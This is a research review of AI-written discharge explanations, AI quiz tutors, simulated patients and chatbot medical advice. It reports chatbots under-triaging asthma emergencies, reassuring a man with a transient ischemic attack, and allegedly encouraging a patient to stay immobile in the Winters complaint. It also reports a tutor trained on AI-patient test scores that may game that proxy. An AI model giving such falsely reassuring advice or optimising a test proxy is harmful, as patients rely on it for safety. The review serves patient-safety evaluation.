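The comprehension studies all used versions of GPT-4, and the researchers collected their data in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI has since retired the version that Bert and colleagues used, so nobody can generate their letter again. Current models are far more capable and follow detailed instructions more reliably.

The basic finding probably still holds for newer models, because it depends mostly on the readers. People understood more when a text explained its terms and what their medicines were for. A newer model that writes at least as clearly should improve comprehension at least somewhat over a clinical summary.

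The size of the gain is much less certain. On the Duke quiz, readers of GPT-4's versions already got 3.1 of 4 questions right, so even a perfect text could add only 0.9. The German test left more room for improvement. Holderried and colleagues distinguish between two of the topics its readers found difficult. In their earlier work, GPT-4 had trouble putting the advice on preventing complications into plain language, so a better model might well help with that. GPT-4 simplified the lifestyle advice more successfully, but readers still did poorly, so the wording doesn't seem to be the main obstacle there and a better model may not help much.

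The old results also can't show how often a new model will leave out or invent something, and they cover few kinds of document. The three studies had more than 1,700 readers, but they saw rewrites of only nine source documents, counting the short and long Italian letters separately. The narrow confidence interval in the Duke study means that similar readers would probably get similar results with the same four pairs of texts. It gives almost no information about results with a different summary, such as one for a patient with six diagnoses and a complicated list of medicines.

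For this reason, a hospital would do better to test 40 documents on a few readers each than one document on 400 readers.

Testing with human readers takes time and money, so some hospitals may want to use simulated patients instead, which are AI models prompted to answer as a person of a certain age, education and background. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* tested whether this works. The researchers gave the same four discharge summaries and ten questions to people from an online panel and to models playing people with matching backgrounds. *AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion* (Yesil, 2026) reports that there were 99 human readers and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both much newer than GPT-4.

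The models' answers matched people's fairly well on factual questions, but less well on questions about how the text came across. The models chose "I don't know" far less often than people did. They imitated highly educated people better than those with little education, and their answers differed most from people's on short but medically complex summaries.

A simulated patient may therefore answer questions correctly about a text that a real patient would not understand. Simulated patients could still help with a first check, since a passage that even a capable model misinterprets probably needs rewriting. But if they all answer correctly, the hospital has learned little about how well patients with the least education would understand the text, and it still needs to test it with some of them.

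## Quizzing patients on their discharge instructions

Readers of the AI version in the German study still failed to mention about a quarter of the key points. A quiz on the patient's own discharge instructions might catch some of these gaps before the patient goes home. Since 2023, researchers have published several systems that give such quizzes, but have tested them mainly on AI models playing patients and on small groups of volunteers.

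### Why questions might work better than rereading

A patient who reads a page twice will recognize it the second time and may mistake that for understanding. A patient who has just failed to answer "How often do you take the new tablet?" is less likely to make that mistake. Psychologists have also found, mostly in studies of students, that people remember a fact better after recalling it than after rereading it.

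*PaniniQA* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was inspired by dialogic reading, a way of reading storybooks with young children. The parent asks a question, evaluates the child's answer, expands on it and has the child repeat it. This helps children learn, but an adult going home with several medicines is in a very different situation, so the evidence on teach-back, in which patients restate their instructions to a clinician, is more relevant.

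### Teach-back and what it costs

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) tested teach-back in an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. The first 239 patients went home after the usual discharge. For the next 244, a nurse stayed after the doctor left and asked the patient to restate the diagnosis, treatment, follow-up plan and reasons to come back. The nurse then explained again whatever the patient couldn't repeat. A researcher then questioned both groups on these topics, and again by phone two to four days later.

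| Patients with incomplete understanding | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Of at least one topic, right after discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| Of when to come back, right after discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| Of at least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| Of when to come back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

The phone call a few days after discharge is a better test than the quiz right after discharge, when patients in the teach-back group had just rehearsed the answers with a nurse and were bound to do well. By the time of the call, the difference between the groups had fallen from 37 percentage points to 19, which is still a large benefit for a short conversation.

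The study was not randomized, and the two groups visited the department in different months. Dutch hospitals also don't usually give emergency patients written instructions, so teach-back may add less where patients have a document to consult.

Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, on top of about 3 minutes for the usual discharge talk. The department sees about 90 patients a day, so if all of them went home after teach-back, nurses would spend about two and a half hours a day on it. A patient leaving a ward with a long medication list would presumably need more time than someone with a sprained wrist.

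Most other studies also found that teach-back helps people learn. The systematic review *Teach-back* (2020) found it effective in 19 of 20 studies, but most of them measured learning immediately afterward. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (2026) found moderately certain evidence from randomized trials that programs with teach-back help parents give the right dose. These programs often included other kinds of help, so it's unclear how much teach-back itself contributed.

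*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026) describes a heart failure program in which 30-day readmissions fell from 27.0% to 10.2%, but teach-back was only one part of the program, so it may not account for the whole drop. Patients can also understand their instructions and still get sicker. In another study, patients who gave correct teach-back answers in the hospital were not significantly less likely to return within 30 days.

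Clinicians also use teach-back much less than they think. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study of resident physicians who believed they used it 60% of the time. They used it 2.5% of the time before training and 53% after. This is the best argument for automating teach-back, because software could quiz every patient, even when clinicians are busy.

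Patients don't always like being quizzed, though. In seven emergency department studies in the *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (2025), teach-back improved comprehension but lowered satisfaction, and patients in one study found it "condescending." Some people may find it less embarrassing to give a wrong answer to a computer than to a nurse, but others may resent being tested by a machine even more.

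### How PaniniQA makes a quiz

PaniniQA builds its questions from facts it finds in the discharge instructions. Suppose they explain that the patient had cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, and that doctors performed an ERCP, a procedure to place a stent and relieve the blockage. The system then works in four steps:

1. **Find the medical events.** A small language model labels words and phrases as one of 11 types, including symptoms, diseases, tests, procedures and treatment goals. Here it should label "ERCP" as a procedure and "cholangitis" as what the procedure was meant to treat.
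2. **Link them.** A second model looks at possible pairs and decides which ones belong together. It can link a symptom to the disease that caused it, a test to its goal, result or implication, and a treatment to its goal or result.
3. **Write the question.** Physicians wrote a template for each kind of link. The system puts "ERCP" into the template for a treatment and its goal and gets "What is the goal of treatment ERCP?" The expected answer is "cholangitis."
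4. **Judge the answer.** ChatGPT receives the instructions, the conversation so far, the question and the patient's answer. It decides whether the answer is correct, partly correct or incorrect and writes a reply.

The templates produce stiff English, but they keep the quiz focused on links that physicians thought patients should understand. For medicines and appointments, PaniniQA instead uses existing software to find details such as a dose or a date, replaces one with a blank, and has GPT-3.5 turn the sentence into an ordinary question. The researchers avoided fill-in-the-blank questions because patients could answer them by finding the matching sentence.

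In one test, the instructions said to take 25 mg of HCTZ (hydrochlorothiazide, a water pill) three times a day. When the system asked for the dosage, the volunteer answered "25mg." ChatGPT marked this partly correct and replied that the dosage was 25 mg three times a day. The correction is useful because a patient who remembered only the "25 mg" might take 25 mg a day instead of 75. A simple program that searched for "25 mg" would have marked the answer correct.

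The volunteer's mistake was understandable, since many people would take "dosage" to mean the amount in one tablet. "How much do you take, and how often?" would have been a better question. The instruction also looks odd, because doctors usually prescribe this drug once or twice a day. The researchers used software to write the test instructions from hospital notes, and the physicians who reviewed them may have missed an error. A quiz based on a wrong instruction would teach patients the mistake and mark right answers as wrong.

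### How well it finds the facts

To train the two models, five medical students marked the important events and links in 458 sets of real discharge instructions. Only one student marked each set. The researchers kept 60 sets aside for the final test.

| | Share of the system's findings that were right | Share of the real ones that it found | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical events | 44% | 54% | 49% |
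| Links between events | 74% | 82% | 78% |

The second model scored much higher on links, but its task was easier because the students had already marked the events. In use, it has to rely on the first model to find them, so the system can generate a question about a link only if it finds both events and then connects them.

If the errors are independent, the separate scores give a rough estimate of how often this would happen. The system found 78% of the symptoms, 74% of the diseases and 80% of the links between them, so it would find all three about 46% of the time (0.78 × 0.74 × 0.80). For a procedure and its goal, as in the ERCP example, the figure is about one in eight, because the system found only 28.5% of treatment goals.

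PaniniQA would therefore never ask about many of the links that the medical students considered important. A patient who got every question right wouldn't know this and might reasonably think they had understood everything. Current LLMs would probably find far more of the events than these small models did.

### What readers learned

Cai and colleagues tested the system on 30 people with bachelor's degrees but no medical education. Each person read five sets of instructions, each under a different condition. In one condition they only read, and in the other four they also answered questions with the instructions still on the screen. Afterward they filled in five to seven blanks from memory, on facts that a medical student had chosen as important.

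| Who wrote the questions | Feedback on answers | Blanks filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A medical student | Yes | 92.7% |
| PaniniQA | Yes | 88.3% |
| A medical student | No | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5, without the event-finding steps | Yes | 74.1% |

Readers scored higher in all four quiz conditions than when they only read. Feedback raised scores by about 12 percentage points when the questions were the same. The choice of questions mattered at least as much. Readers who got feedback scored almost 19 points higher with the medical student's questions than with GPT-3.5's. The difference between the medical student and PaniniQA could be due to chance, since each condition had only 30 readings.

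People who took a quiz presumably spent longer with the instructions, and the study had no group that spent the same time rereading them, so these scores don't show that quizzing works better than rereading. The quiz also gave people an advantage if it covered the facts that were later blanked out. This advantage may have been largest with the human-written questions, because a medical student's judgment determined both those questions and the blanks.

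All 30 readers were graduates and took the test right after the quiz. The Delft study suggests that much of the advantage could disappear within days. PaniniQA's result is still encouraging because the test measured what people remembered, not just how well they thought they understood.

### Bad questions and wrong verdicts

Three medical reviewers found that without PaniniQA's event-finding steps, GPT-3.5 often wrote questions about things that weren't in the instructions. One question was about what the patient should expect at a follow-up visit, which the instructions didn't describe. Another required patients to know why a heart attack causes chest pain, which is medical knowledge they don't need.

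A question can be useful even if the discharge instructions don't answer it, because it can reveal a gap in them. For a patient with a stent in their airway, GPT-3.5 generated a question about how to look after the stent. The instructions didn't explain this, but the reviewers said they would ask it too. A well-designed tool could send such a question to a clinician before the patient leaves. It should not make up an answer or quiz the patient on it.

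PaniniQA's own questions had other kinds of errors. In one case, the system labeled throat swelling, a symptom, as a disease and asked which treatment "is applied to disease swelling in your throat."

ChatGPT sometimes misjudged the volunteers' answers. A medical student reviewed 192 of its replies from 30 conversations and found 86.4% of them correct, which leaves about 26 wrong replies, or nearly one per conversation. In one conversation, a volunteer correctly answered that their blood pressure had gone down and their breathing had improved. ChatGPT called this partly correct and mentioned only the breathing. A patient might conclude that the medicine hadn't helped their blood pressure.

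ChatGPT can also mark an answer correct when the patient has misunderstood the instructions. In one set of instructions, the patient was to stop losartan, a blood pressure medicine, and take a changed dose of Lasix (a brand of furosemide). Asked whether to keep taking losartan, the volunteer answered "no, changed to lasix." ChatGPT said only that the answer was correct. Cai and colleagues criticize the reply for teaching too little, but the larger problem is that the volunteer may have thought Lasix was a replacement for losartan, and ChatGPT didn't ask what they meant, as a nurse probably would have.

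Another reply, which the researchers present as a success, has a similar flaw. The volunteer was asked which medicine treated the patient's low heart rate and high blood pressure, and named guaifenesin and nifedipine. Guaifenesin loosens mucus and is not a blood pressure drug. ChatGPT called the answer correct, then explained that guaifenesin was for the patient's airway stent. The explanation was right but contradicted the verdict. A patient in a hurry might have noticed only the word "correct."

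Current models are much stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023 and would probably avoid most of these errors. The losartan answer would still be difficult to judge, because a patient could give it with either a correct understanding or a dangerous one. The tool needs to ask a second question in such cases, and its designers should test it on ambiguous answers as well as clearly right and wrong ones.

### Giving hints

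*EHRTutor* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 for the whole process to try to fix several of PaniniQA's weaknesses. The researchers guide the model to write questions about tests, medicines, complications and progress, and follow-up, because without such guidance it wrote trivial ones, such as when the patient was admitted. A separate step then discards any question that can't be answered from the discharge instructions.

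EHRTutor differs from PaniniQA mainly in how it responds to a wrong answer. PaniniQA tells the patient the right answer, while EHRTutor gives a hint and lets them try again. At the end, EHRTutor writes a summary that includes whatever the patient had trouble with. A nurse could also use the summary to spend two minutes on those points instead of going through all the instructions.

Hints make patients think, but they don't suit every question. A patient who has forgotten why they had a scan can safely guess again. But if a patient says they take a blood thinner twice as often as prescribed, the tool should immediately tell them how often to take it, because a second wrong guess could leave them more confused.

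Two medical students with hospital internship experience rated EHRTutor highly. They gave it 5 out of 5 for the factual accuracy of its replies and a lower 4.36 for its decisions about what to do next, a score that also covers whether it judged the patient's answer correctly. An AI model played the patient and gave correct, wrong or irrelevant answers at random, so the study did not test whether EHRTutor helps real patients learn.

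Zhang and colleagues also point out that the model may treat the instructions as a complete list of the patient's symptoms. If a patient mentions a real symptom that the ward team didn't write down, the system could mark the answer wrong. This would be worse than an ordinary marking error, because the patient may know something the hospital missed. Questions about symptoms should therefore allow for answers that aren't in the record, and the tool should pass those answers on to staff.

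Later systems have moved from a fixed quiz toward conversation. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to explain discharge notes in a chat. After each practice conversation, an AI patient took a comprehension test, and the training rewarded the chatbot when it scored well. This is much cheaper than hiring people to judge thousands of conversations.

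The team also tested the chatbot, NoteAid, on people. Thirteen students played patients and learned about a discharge note in a 15-minute chat, without seeing the note. They then answered questions about the note.

| Who taught the student | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student without expertise | 5 | 65.0% |
| NoteAid | 4 | 71.9% |
| An expert | 4 | 75.0% |

The test is far too small to support the researchers' conclusion that NoteAid surpassed non-expert humans. Each note had five to ten questions, so four students gave between 20 and 40 answers in total. The difference between NoteAid and the non-experts is at most about three answers.

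### Testing tutors on AI patients

A bad tutor could mislead real patients, so researchers often start with simulated ones. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients to compare 18 models as discharge educators. Each model explained 49 real discharge notes to patients with different levels of education and health literacy. Some patients were anxious, and others avoided the subject. The conversations covered the diagnosis, tests and treatment, medicines, care at home, follow-up and when to return to the hospital. The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice exam based only on the conversation.

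Exam scores ranged from 53% for patients using the weakest model to 85% for those using GPT-5-mini. Patients may have learned almost nothing from the weakest model. Each question had a right answer, a plausible wrong one and an irrelevant one, so anyone who ruled out the irrelevant option and guessed between the other two would score about 50%.

Most models communicated better with simulated patients who had high health literacy. Another AI model rated the language in those conversations as clearer and the replies as more empathetic and better suited to the patient. The factual accuracy of the models' written summaries hardly changed with the patients' literacy. Within one family of models, the larger ones tended to show a wider gap between patients with high and low literacy. The overall trend, based on only six models, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

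This is worrying because people with low health literacy need the most help. But another model rated the quality of the replies, and its ratings don't establish that these patients learned less. Simulated patients with high literacy may also have asked clearer questions, which are easier to answer well.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, with 320 cases and eight models. Its simulated patients answered open questions instead of choosing from a list. Before the questions, the researchers removed the medical details from the patient's prompt, so the patient had to rely on what the tutor had said. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.70 out of 1 for covering the necessary topics and 0.72 for the patient's comprehension.

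The coverage score probably understates how much the models covered. One checklist item was whether the tutor had discussed the patient's procedures, and the tutor lost credit for not doing so even if the patient hadn't had any. The comprehension score doesn't have this problem.

Patients' scores varied widely with their personality. With GPT-5.5, neutral patients scored 0.80 and distrustful ones scored 0.53. All eight models did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. In *DischargeSim*, anxious patients had received more supportive replies than other patients, so a kind tone may not be enough to help anxious patients take in the facts.

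Two emergency physicians chatted with 48 of the simulated patients in *DischargeBench* and mostly found them convincing. This usefully shows that the simulated patients talk like real ones, but it doesn't show that they understand and forget the same things, which the comprehension scores depend on.

### How closely AI patients match people

*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, by Ma and colleagues (October 2026), tests this assumption most directly. It compared 99 people's answers about four discharge summaries with answers from four models playing people with similar backgrounds. The models imitated highly educated people better than less educated people.

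For the factual questions, the table gives the average distance between the most common AI answer and the most common human answer, counted in steps along the list of options. The last row compares two random halves of the same human group.

| Factual questions | People without a college degree | People with a college degree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
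| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Two halves of the human group | 0.44 | 0.36 |

No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The gap between the education groups is small for most models, and part of it may arise because people without a degree disagreed with each other more, which makes their most common answer harder to match.

The gap was much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the two questions about how clear and how difficult the summary was. Its answers were 1.63 steps away from those of people without a degree and 0.75 steps away from those of people with one. When it simulated someone with little education, it tended to rate the summaries as less clear than real people did. On three of the four summaries, people without a degree most often answered that the text was "very clear." A hospital relying on this model would expect such patients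 to say they were confused, when many would say the text was clear.

The models' answers were also overconfident. On several factual questions, between 54% and 87% of people answered that the summary didn't provide the information or that they didn't know. Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that the information was there. It may well have been right, since a capable model can find details that an ordinary reader misses. But the hospital needs to learn when readers can't find the information, and the simulation doesn't show that.

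The researchers told the models to reply with a single letter, so the models could not express doubt. Letting Sonnet 4.5 reason first brought its factual answers on one summary much closer to people's, but it made almost no difference for GPT-5.2. On the questions that offered "I don't know" as an option, Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 24%.

The study's largest mismatch between people and Sonnet 4.5 may not be real. It came from a question about when to call the doctor, which let people tick several symptoms. Sonnet 4.5 always chose "all of the above," while people's ticks were split almost equally among fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. Most people may have ticked all three, which would explain the near-equal split and be nearly the same answer as Sonnet 4.5's.

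Only six people in the human group were 55 or older, so even a model that matched the group perfectly could poorly represent an 80-year-old who has just had a heart attack.

These results matter for every quiz system that researchers have tested only on simulated patients. A tutor is most important when the patient gives a wrong answer or has none. If simulated patients rarely admit that they don't know, the test includes few of these situations, and the exam scores afterward are likely to be too high. NoteAid could have a more lasting problem, because its training rewarded whatever helped an AI patient pass the test.

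The two benchmarks used other models to simulate patients, and these simulated patients learned from a conversation instead of a document, so the size of the error could differ. As with written summaries, simulated patients are best used for a first check, such as rejecting a tutor that skips the medicines or gives unsafe advice.

Of the systems described here, only PaniniQA and NoteAid have been used to teach people, none of whom had just left a hospital. A useful trial would give all patients the same plain-language version, then add an AI quiz for one group and teach-back by a nurse for another. All patients would get a phone call a few days later, as in Delft. The trial should also report how many patients gave up on the quiz, because people who are tired or in pain may not want to take a test.

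## What can go wrong when patients rely on the AI explanation

An error in a plain-language version harms a patient only if the patient acts on it or fails to act because of it. Patients or pharmacists catch many errors before that happens. But a patient can also come to harm when every sentence in the explanation is true.

### From explanation to harm

A patient can stay at home too long if the AI explanation leaves out a warning sign. In a hypothetical case, a man goes home after an asthma attack, and his discharge summary includes the line "Return if reliever inhaler needed more than every 4 hours." The AI explanation includes only "Use your blue inhaler when you feel short of breath." That night he follows this instruction and uses the inhaler every hour. By the time he reaches the hospital the next morning, he is far sicker than he would have been if he had returned that night.

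*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his sixties who had double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed the procedure called this a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, the man was already wondering about a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. It said this was possible and usually temporary, and he stayed home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. The diagnosis was a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

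The title blames ChatGPT, which is only partly fair. The doctor had already called the symptom harmless, and ChatGPT advised the man to tell his doctor about it. But he already had the right instruction and relied on a more comforting answer instead. He later described the doctors' explanation as "partly incomprehensible" and the chatbot's as "valuable, precise and understandable." When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, it urged seeking care without delay, but a patient who hopes for good news is unlikely to phrase the question that way.

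A fluent explanation can also leave out the doctor's uncertainty. For example, a woman's summary might read, "Syncope, likely vasovagal. Arrhythmia not excluded, 2-week monitor." Her doctors suspect that she fainted from a harmless drop in blood pressure, but they haven't ruled out a dangerous heart rhythm. If the AI writes, "You fainted because your blood pressure dropped for a moment. You will wear a heart monitor for two weeks," she may think the cause is settled and take the itchy monitor off early. A version that keeps the uncertainty is about as easy to read: "You probably fainted because your blood pressure dropped, but the monitor will check for a heart rhythm problem." The intensive care prompts tell the AI to keep every "no," "not" and "without," and a hospital could add "likely," "possible" and "not excluded" to that list.

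Even an accurate plain-language version goes out of date. Suppose a man with heart failure goes home on 80 mg of furosemide a day, and his wife fills his pill box every Sunday from the plain-language version on the refrigerator. A week later, a blood test shows strain on his kidneys, and his primary care doctor phones him to halve the dose. He forgets to tell his wife and keeps taking 80 mg. The original summary is just as outdated, but she would not have filled the pill box from it. People will keep using a good explanation for longer than the original, so it needs a prominent date and a line saying that later instructions from a doctor replace it.

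A clear explanation can also make patients feel informed enough to stop asking questions. For example, a woman starting the blood thinner apixaban might have no questions for the nurse because the plain version explains the drug so well. But she also takes naproxen for her back, which she buys herself, so it isn't in her record. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. A confusing page might have led her to ask whether she could still take her painkillers, and the ward would have learned about the naproxen. Bert's Italian readers felt readier to act without further explanation after reading the AI letter, which could lead to this kind of harm. Staff might catch the problem by asking what patients take that the hospital didn't prescribe, since asking whether they have any questions won't help much here.

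Follow-up chats can move from explaining the record to giving new advice. A patient with heart failure might ask what "low-sodium diet" means in the discharge summary, then ask which salt substitute to buy. Many substitutes contain potassium, which can reach dangerous levels in someone who takes spironolactone, a common heart failure drug. No clinician gave the advice in the second answer, but it appears in the same chat and the same tone as the first. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to the hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to eat less salt.

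Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges harm that developed over months. According to the complaint, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, uploaded X-rays and lab results to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. In February 2025 he asked whether certain results of a prostate test were typical of one of his conditions. ChatGPT gave an explanation, asked whether the results were his and offered to help with a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and that ChatGPT later diagnosed a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. In July 2025 he nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. His doctors thought the clots were probably caused by his immobility.

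These are allegations, and his lawyers chose which messages to quote. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The case is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice (The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*). Some of the drift came from ChatGPT's own offers, such as "Would you like specific strategies to target your situation?" Whatever the court decides, a hospital can remove such offers from its tool and have it suggest a question for the patient to ask the ward instead.

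### When the public used chatbots for medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), a randomized study, provides the best evidence on how people use medical answers from a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

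The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different AI model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose one of five levels of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

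The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while chatting with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
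| Person chose the right level of care | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of the control group did so. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

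The table shows two separate losses, the first of which came before the model answered. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms, but the model correctly sent one to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

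The second loss was larger. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but people named one at the end in only about a third. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. People chose among these little better than chance, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were relevant. Two people explained their choice in terms better suited to a human adviser than a program, one of them saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident." Others handled mistakes well and got the conversation back on track.

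Testing the models without people would have missed most of this. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's. Scores on medical exam questions didn't reliably predict how real people would do either.

The study's findings apply only partly to discharged patients. Its participants worked from invented symptoms, so they lacked a sick person's fear and knowledge of how the illness feels. They also had to work out what was wrong without a discharge record. Discharged patients usually have a diagnosis already, and a tool that reads the record doesn't need them to report it. The comprehension studies, in which the AI text helped, are much better evidence of how well a tool can explain the record.

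But a symptom that starts after discharge isn't in the record, so the patient has to describe it, as these participants did, and both losses could recur. The second could also affect an ordinary explanation if the one sentence that matters is surrounded by several that don't. The models date from 2024, and current ones have more knowledge and probably generate better questions. That should reduce the first loss more than the second, which depends on what people do with a correct answer.

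### Answers from the patient's own record

Giving a chatbot access to the patient's record should help fill in missing information. Google researchers tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They matched 2,257 health questions, some of which patients had asked their care teams, with real, de-identified records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered with no record, with a basic summary of the person's conditions and medicines, or with full clinical notes averaging more than 10,000 words.

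Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, average helpfulness was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the basic summary and 0.49 with the full notes. Clinicians therefore found the answers much more helpful with the basic summary than without a record, but the full notes brought no further improvement. Their ratings of safety and accuracy did not differ significantly, partly because they were already high without a record.

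The record also introduced new errors. Automated raters flagged mistakes about time in 2.8% of answers based on the summary and 5.7% of those based on the full notes. Some answers treated discontinued medicines as current. This is the same problem as in the furosemide example, but here the chatbot would be repeating the old dose despite having the whole record. When asked about mammogram results, Gemini invented some if it had only the summary, but said the record didn't contain any if it had the full notes. Other answers were too narrow. One answer about treating red skin made suggestions based only on the person's known conditions, which a clinician thought could be harmful because the cause might be new. Recently discharged patients face the same risk if a tool attributes every symptom to the illness they were admitted for.

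Google was testing its own model, and its researchers paired most questions with a record that only made the question plausible. The study therefore measures the quality of the answers, not what patients did with them. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) also measures only answer quality. In this benchmark, models answer a series of questions about a patient's discharge summaries, and another model marks whether the answers contradict the summaries.

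Independent researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, soon after its launch in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote 60 short cases and ran each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

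The 52% figure covers only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the product made no such errors in 128 responses. The prompt also forced it to choose one of four options, whereas in an ordinary chat it might have explained when to go sooner. The asthma failures still matter because hospitals send people home after asthma attacks every day. The man whose plain version omitted the four-hour rule might well have asked a chatbot that night, and this product could have told him to wait.

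Adding findings such as lab values and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing unnecessary doctor visits, but it didn't help in the emergencies. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none when it also included normal lab results. Discharge records contain many normal results, so anyone testing a record-linked tool should check that these don't make it overlook a serious complaint. OpenAI has since updated its models, and the newer ones may do better.

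### Whether patients notice errors

Most of these risks would be small if patients reliably spotted mistakes. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers about common health problems. Five of the answers were inaccurate.

| Inaccurate advice about | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
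|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

People trusted the inaccurate answers much less than the accurate ones. But for chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision, fewer than half recognized the inaccurate advice as wrong. People who felt confident about understanding health information weren't significantly more or less trusting. Whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

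The researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check, and showed everyone the answers in the same order. Errors in a plain-language discharge summary are probably harder to catch than errors in these answers, because common sense helps somewhat in judging advice about heartburn but not in knowing whether the dose was 5 mg or 10 mg. The older *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) is less reassuring still, because its participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers and rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

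A warning may help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned later reported noticing errors in an AI's recommendations, compared with 82% of those who weren't. But they were classifying samples and could see the evidence themselves. A patient who reads "AI can make mistakes" above a page about her heart can't tell which sentence to doubt. It would be more useful to tell patients which items to check and against what, such as doses against the pharmacy label.

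### When patients know that AI wrote the text

Telling patients about the AI seems to lower their satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke in late 2023 for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Each person read replies to invented messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Either a doctor or GPT-3.5 wrote each reply. The label on the reply named a human author, an AI author or no author, and it was sometimes false.

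People rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Labeling a reply as AI rather than human lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points, regardless of who wrote it. Overall, 78% were satisfied with replies labeled as AI and 82% with those labeled as human. A hospital can therefore disclose its use of AI with little loss in satisfaction.

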